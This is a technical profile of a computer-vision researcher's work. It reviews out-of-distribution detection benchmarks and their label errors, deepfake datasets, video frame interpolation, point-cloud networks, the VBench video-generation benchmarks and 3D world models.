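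These errors penalise good models. One test picture showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges behind it. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a mistake. A weaker one predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with detecting an unfamiliar image.

The OpenOOD teams have dealt with part of the problem. The 2022 version used a filtered selection from Species, so the 57% may not apply to it. Version 1.5 dropped Species and added NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one. But it kept Textures and added SSB-hard, which accounts for half of the near score on ImageNet.

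If an ideal detector gave the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that contain familiar objects the same scores as other familiar images, it would rank the two groups correctly only half the time. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would then be roughly 79, and even with a perfect 100 on NINCO, its near average would be about 90. The record of 82 is therefore closer to the practical limit than it looks, although a detector can exceed that limit by failing to detect the familiar objects.

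### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raised a deeper objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favours one of its classes over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what separates trucks from dogs. If a dog shares the features that the network uses to recognise trucks, the network will confidently label it a truck.

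They tested this by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. A method that measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training classes had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network produced similar features for dogs and cats. Confidence can also be low for familiar pictures, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes and no single label is clearly right. Confidence-based methods separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

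The usual remedies have drawbacks. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar test images resembled the examples in that class. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most of the semantic-shift tests, but cut its accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures of familiar classes by more than 10%.

Li and colleagues are right that a classifier's confidence can't guarantee detection, but calling the whole approach "fundamentally flawed" goes too far. An imperfect warning can still be useful, and the best methods in version 1.5 do far better than chance. Their own results suggest that large networks already hold most of the necessary information. They trained a simple classifier on familiar and unfamiliar examples, using features from DINOv2, a network that Meta pre-trained on a huge collection of unlabelled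 images. The classifier's error on a hard test set was only a little over 5%. It is difficult, however, to know which features to use before seeing the unfamiliar inputs.

This makes the benchmarks better for comparing methods than for deciding whether a particular system is safe. A self-driving car may encounter a different kind of strange object each time, and an average score on photographs of plants and textures gives little idea of how well it would handle them.

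### The field in 2025 and 2026

Detectors still often fail on the newest test sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 images in ImageNet's own test data that show none of its 1,000 classes. One was a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in style. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best detector built on an ImageNet classifier also accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones, and no detector of any kind accepted less than 51%. These images are unusually hard, since each had already fooled a person and over half show close relatives of an ImageNet class, such as another breed of dog, but a detector ought to catch such near misses.

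OpenOOD remains in use, but it hasn't fully standardised the field. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows the version 1.5 rules for its harder image tests. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), however, counts the OpenImage-O test set as near, while version 1.5 counts it as far. Readers therefore can't compare the two papers' "near" scores directly.

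Much of the recent work uses vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures to text. These models were trained on so many kinds of picture that "unfamiliar" usually means "not on the user's list of classes". *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that the usual tests compare detectors using a given list of classes and don't show which concepts each model can recognise.

In an early test included in version 1.5, CLIP was clearly better than an ordinary classifier on far images but not on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CLIP needed its own detectors. One such detector, NegLabel, gives CLIP a long list of extra words unlike the familiar class names and flags any picture that matches the extra words better than the class names. According to *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), NegLabel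 has an average AUROC of 94.77 over four common test sets.

That average includes a suspiciously high score of 93.15 on Places. If these are the same Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, 59.5% of them contain familiar objects. To reach 93.15, NegLabel would have to rate ordinary ImageNet pictures as more familiar than these mislabelled ones at least 88% of the time. Much of its success on Places would then come from flagging pictures it should accept.

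Newer models have not solved the problem. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) added a language model that can also process images, but this raised AUROC on ImageNet's far sets by less than 0.3 points over an earlier method. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), which uses a large set of industrial images, CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on a task with almonds. This matters for factories because their products may be rare in the internet pictures CLIP learned from.

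Covariate shift is also still a problem for models that answer questions about pictures. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored about 93 on ordinary data, but 58 and 42 on two sets of shifted data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Synthetic faces and statements on safety

Liu has also worked on detecting synthetic and altered faces. He was the last author of *ForgeryNet* (2021), a dataset of 2.9 million images and more than 220,000 videos for training and testing forgery detectors. With Rui Shao and Tianxing Wu, he wrote *Detecting and Recovering Sequential DeepFake Manipulation* (2022), about faces edited in several steps, such as first the hair and then the smile. Their system lists the edits in order instead of only classifying the face as real or fake, which makes it easier to reconstruct the original.

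The clearest remarks on safety under Liu's name are in co-written papers. The survey's main example is a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets something it has never seen. OpenOOD's short passage on safety is broader and suggests that detectors could reveal malicious use, network intruders and attempts to make a system fail. The passage cites several papers by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the paper, so it may reflect Hendrycks's concerns more than Liu's. The version 1.5 paper adds that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors, which limits their value against deliberate misuse.

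Liu has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk, AI alignment or regulation. His award citations focus on mixed reality and generative AI.

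## Video generation, 3D scenes and world models in his current research

Most of Liu's recent papers are about making pictures, video and 3D scenes instead of labelling them. The work involves four tasks. On a street where a car is approaching a crossing and a pedestrian is waiting, a recognition system labels the car, the pedestrian and the crossing. A reconstruction system recovers the street's 3D shape from photographs or laser scans, so a user can view it from a spot where nobody took a picture. A generator makes a street that doesn't exist, perhaps from the description "a wet street at night". A world model predicts what will happen next, often in response to an action, such as whether the car will stop in time if the driver brakes now.

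Researchers can check recognition and reconstruction against the real street, but generators are hard to test because there is no single correct street to compare a generated one with. World models are also hard to test because many futures are possible, though some are clearly wrong, such as one in which a car drives through a pedestrian as if nothing were there.

### Two early works

Liu began working on video generation as a doctoral student. *Video Frame Synthesis using Deep Voxel Flow* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to fill in a missing frame between two others, which can turn ordinary video into slow motion. Older software estimated how each pixel moved and made obvious mistakes when the estimate was wrong. Some newer networks generated every colour from scratch, often producing blurry pictures. Deep Voxel Flow estimates the movement with a network but copies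 the colours from the neighbouring frames.

For each pixel (x, y) of the missing frame, the network predicts a movement (Δx, Δy) and a blending weight Δt. The new colour is

Y(x, y) = (1 − Δt) · A(x − Δx, y − Δy) + Δt · B(x + Δx, y + Δy),

where A is the frame before and B is the frame after. If the car moves ten pixels to the right between A and B, the network should predict Δx = 5 for the pixels on the car. It then takes their colours from five pixels to the left in A and five pixels to the right in B. If the car hides part of the pedestrian in B, Δt should be close to 0 there, so that the colour comes from A.

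To train the network, the team removed the middle frame from each set of three consecutive frames and compared the network's version with the original. This needs no labels, so any video can serve as training data. On a standard set of test videos, the network scored 35.8 decibels for pixel accuracy, compared with 34.2 for EpicFlow, a leading method for estimating movement, which means its squared error was about 30% lower. Twenty people who compared the slow-motion videos also preferred the network's to EpicFlow's. The network failed most often on repetitive patterns, where several places in a frame match equally well, and it can't copy anything that neither input frame shows.

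The paper contradicts the claim in PSTA's award citation that Liu developed the first generative AI framework for this task. It describes several earlier networks that generated frames and compares its method with one from 2016.

His other influential early work in this area was on 3D recognition. A laser scan records a street as a point cloud, a list of positions that doesn't show which points belong to the same object. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, a network that classifies such scans and divides them into parts. Liu, then at Berkeley, was the third of six authors.

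An earlier network, PointNet, processed each point separately and missed much of the local shape. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours, 20 of them in the main test, and processes the links. Its edge convolution has two steps:

e_ijm = ReLU(θ_m · (x_j − x_i) + φ_m · x_i)

x′_im = max_j e_ijm

Here x_i describes a point and x_j one of its neighbours, at first just by their coordinates. θ_m and φ_m are weights the network learns for feature m, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The term with θ_m depends only on the neighbour's position relative to the point, so it captures local shape, such as the edge of the kerb, and stays the same if the whole scan shifts. The term with φ_m keeps information about where the point is. The order in which the neighbours are listed doesn't matter, because the formula takes the maximum over them.

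After each layer, DGCNN finds the nearest neighbours again, using the new features x′ instead of positions in space. Two lampposts at opposite ends of the street can then become neighbours because they have similar features. In the paper's examples, the legs of a table end up close together in feature space.

DGCNN classified 92.9% of objects correctly on ModelNet40, a set of computer-made shapes in 40 categories, compared with 89.2% for PointNet and 92.3% for the best rival. Recomputing the links, the idea the network is named after, added only 0.7 percentage points. On scans of indoor rooms, DGCNN scored 56.1 for overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones, compared with 65.4 for PointCNN, although the paper's introduction claims state-of-the-art results on that dataset.

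The method has spread because many kinds of data come as scattered points. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Neutron Identification in Water Cherenkov Detectors* (2022) applies it to particle physics, and *Three-dimentional reconstruction of complex, dynamic population canopy architecture for crops* (2025) uses it to complete scans of rapeseed plants. According to Liu, DGCNN won a Frontiers of Science Award in 2023 and became the second most cited paper in the history of the journal *ACM Transactions on Graphics*.

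### How VBench judges generated video

Researchers used to rate video generators mostly with single numbers, such as the Fréchet Video Distance, which often don't match human judgement. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), a survey from outside the group, adds that measures designed for still images miss problems such as objects that change over time. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single number with 16 separate scores. Liu's student Ziqi Huang was one of its four joint first authors, and Liu was one of three corresponding authors.

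Each score uses a set of roughly 100 prompts, the written descriptions a model turns into videos. Some related scores share a set. Seven scores rate the video itself, and nine rate how well it matches the prompt.

| Dimension | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Whether the car keeps its appearance | Similarity of image features across frames |
| Background consistency | Whether the street keeps its appearance | Similarity of image features across frames |
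| Temporal flickering | Unstable fine detail | Pixel differences between frames of a still scene |
| Motion smoothness | Whether movement looks natural | A network trained to fill in missing frames |
| Dynamic degree | Amount of movement | A program that estimates motion |
| Aesthetic quality, imaging quality | Beauty; blur, noise and over-exposure | Networks that predict quality ratings |
| Object class, multiple objects, colour, spatial relationship | Whether the right things appear, in the right colours and places | A program that detects and describes objects |
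| Human action | Whether a person does what the prompt describes | An action recognition network |
| Scene | Whether the setting is right | A program that writes captions |
| Appearance style, temporal style, overall consistency | Whether the look, camera work and content fit the prompt | Similarity between features of the video and the text |

Separate scores make it easier to notice when a model does well for the wrong reason. A video in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent, and Huang and colleagues suspected that LaVie, a video model that some of them had worked on, partly benefited from this. In the clearest case, reported later in *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the commercial model Gen-2 scored above 99% for both smoothness and lack of flickering but only 19% for dynamic degree.

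To check the scores against human judgement, the original team showed people pairs of videos made from the same prompt by two of four models. For each dimension, the annotators chose the better video or called it a tie. The team then calculated each model's win rate from the annotators' choices and from VBench's scores. The two rates were often close, but on background consistency LaVie won 85% of its comparisons according to VBench and only 65% according to the annotators. On object class, it won 58% according to VBench and 79% according to the annotators. VBench is therefore more reliable for spotting large differences between models than for measuring how large those differences are.

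*VBench++* also added tests for models that animate a photograph, as well as tests of bias and safety. The safety test used 90 prompts that seem harmless but could lead to violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe videos. The best of six text-to-video models scored 54%, so automatic detectors apparently flagged almost half of its videos.

The gender test uses ten videos for each neutral prompt, such as "the portrait of an artist". The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the videos become more one-sided, and a seven-to-three split scores 0.6. LaVie averaged 0.23, so about 89% of the videos for a typical prompt showed the same gender. Even an unbiased model would average only about 0.75, since ten random results rarely split evenly.

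### What VBench-2.0 changed

By 2025, the best models scored close to the maximum on several of the original dimensions. Their videos looked good but could still contain errors, such as a person biting into a hamburger that stays whole. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 new tests to catch such errors, covering human bodies, creativity, control, physics and common sense.

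Many of the tests use a model that answers questions about video. For a video of someone eating a hamburger, the questions include whether the person's mouth touches it and whether it is smaller afterwards, and the video passes only if every answer is right. For a long story, the model first describes the video, and a language model then compares the description with the prompt. To find deformed bodies, the team trained its own detectors on about 150,000 pictures of people, hands and faces.

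These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Sora (480p) | Kling 1.6 | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | 86.5 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 59.7 |
| Mechanics, such as gravity and buoyancy | 62.2 | 65.6 | 76.1 | 80.8 |
| Actions have the right effects | 34.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| An object changes as described | 8.1 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| A story with several scenes | 11.7 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 12.4 |

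All four models were bad at showing simple changes, such as a river turning from blue to brown. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the captions in the training data rarely describe how things change. The models also did poorly on stories, which is less surprising because they made single clips of about five to ten seconds.

The mechanics scores are harder to interpret. The team used a program to add detail to the prompts for every model except Sora, which may have its own rewriter. Zheng and colleagues suggest that physics may not be the main difficulty, because a well-written prompt can lead a model to a plausible result. But if the prompt already describes the result, the video model only has to illustrate it, whereas a world model has to predict what happens when the driver brakes.

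The comparison with human judgement is also weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 95% for human anatomy, but this comes from only four models, and it is high mainly because CogVideoX-1.5 scores by far the worst both on VBench-2.0 and with people. HunyuanVideo ranks first on VBench-2.0 but third with people. Zheng and colleagues describe their figures as rank correlations, but the correlation between these two rankings is only 0.4.

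Automatic judges also miss some errors. In a test where a dog must run from one side of an object to the other, a video with two dogs, one on each side, can pass. The main judge, LLaVA-Video, which Liu co-authored, is a fairly small model. A stronger judge might give different scores, so results from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable.

### The claim about Meta and Nvidia

According to PSTA, Liu led one of the earliest efforts to build open-source video generation models, which surpassed Meta's and Nvidia's commercial models at the time. This probably refers to LaVie, a 2023 text-to-video model. Liu was the last of its 20 authors. Many of the same people built a later model, Vchitect-2.0.

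The claim to have been early is reasonable, but the claim about Meta and Nvidia is unproven. PSTA doesn't name the rival models or the test, and the published VBench tables include no models from either company. In the first table, LaVie scored highest of four models on 11 of the 16 dimensions. This is decent evidence that it was competitive in 2023, although Lin, Qiao and Liu were the senior authors on both the LaVie and VBench papers.

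LaVie soon fell behind. In the 2024 results, the commercial model Gen-3 beat it on 11 of the 16 dimensions, with an especially large gap in placing objects correctly (65% to 34%). LaVie is almost certainly far behind the leading generators of late 2026. Vchitect-2.0 is newer, but the first VBench-2.0 comparison didn't include it.

### From 3D scenes to world models

Much of the group's current work generates scenes directly in 3D. MMLab@NTU lists 3DTopia-XL, with Zhaoxi Chen as first author and Liu as last, among its papers at CVPR 2025, where it was a "highlight". 3DTopia-XL generates single objects using diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It applies diffusion to "primitives", small building blocks that together form the object.

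Two other papers from that year deal with whole scenes. GaussianCity generates cities of unlimited size, representing them as many soft, coloured blobs. DynamicCity generates laser scans of scenes with moving objects. For the street in the example, 3DTopia-XL might supply a bench, GaussianCity the buildings and DynamicCity a scan of the traffic.

Lingdong Kong and colleagues (2025), in *3D and 4D World Modeling*, survey this area, where "4D" means three dimensions plus time. Liu was the last of more than twenty authors. They describe world models as systems that let a machine understand, represent and predict its surroundings. The field has no standard definition, which they blame for inconsistent claims, so they sort models by what they produce:

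- Video models produce ordinary pictures of the street over time.
- Occupancy models divide the space into small cells and predict which ones contain something.
- LiDAR models produce the points that a laser scanner would record.

The survey also separates three kinds of input that can guide a model: the shape of the scene, an action, and a description of what the scene contains. Action is the most useful for deciding whether a video generator is also a world model. A convincing clip of a car stopping is little evidence by itself, because the model should also show the car continuing if the driver doesn't brake and stopping later if the road is wet.

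Liu also worked on related questions in other projects from 2025. Huang lists WorldLens, which evaluates world models for driving, and VChain, which is meant to add step-by-step visual reasoning to video generation and won an outstanding paper award at a workshop. Another project, Uni-MMMU, tests models that both understand and generate images. The group also develops open multimodal models, which combine language with images or video, such as LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 from September 2025. EgoLife, a project on assistants that use first-person video, is close to Liu's newest work with Ropedia and with recordings of people doing tasks at home. Such recordings show actions together with their results, which a world model needs to learn.

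### Pocket universes

Liu's long-term aim is to generate "pocket universes" instantly on personal devices. According to PSTA, this is partly meant to connect generations and preserve memories. In June 2025, Liu gave an invited talk at a workshop on efficient and on-device generation. FasterCache, one of his papers from that year, speeds up video models without retraining them.

The aim was still a long way off in early 2025. HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5 took more than five minutes to make a five-to-ten-second clip on eight A100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. They would have needed to run at least 30 times faster to keep up with playback on that hardware, and a phone has only a small fraction of its power. Generating a 3D scene once and then moving a camera through it is probably more practical, because the device doesn't have to generate every frame from scratch. That would work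 for an empty street, but a model would still have to predict what the car and the pedestrian do next.
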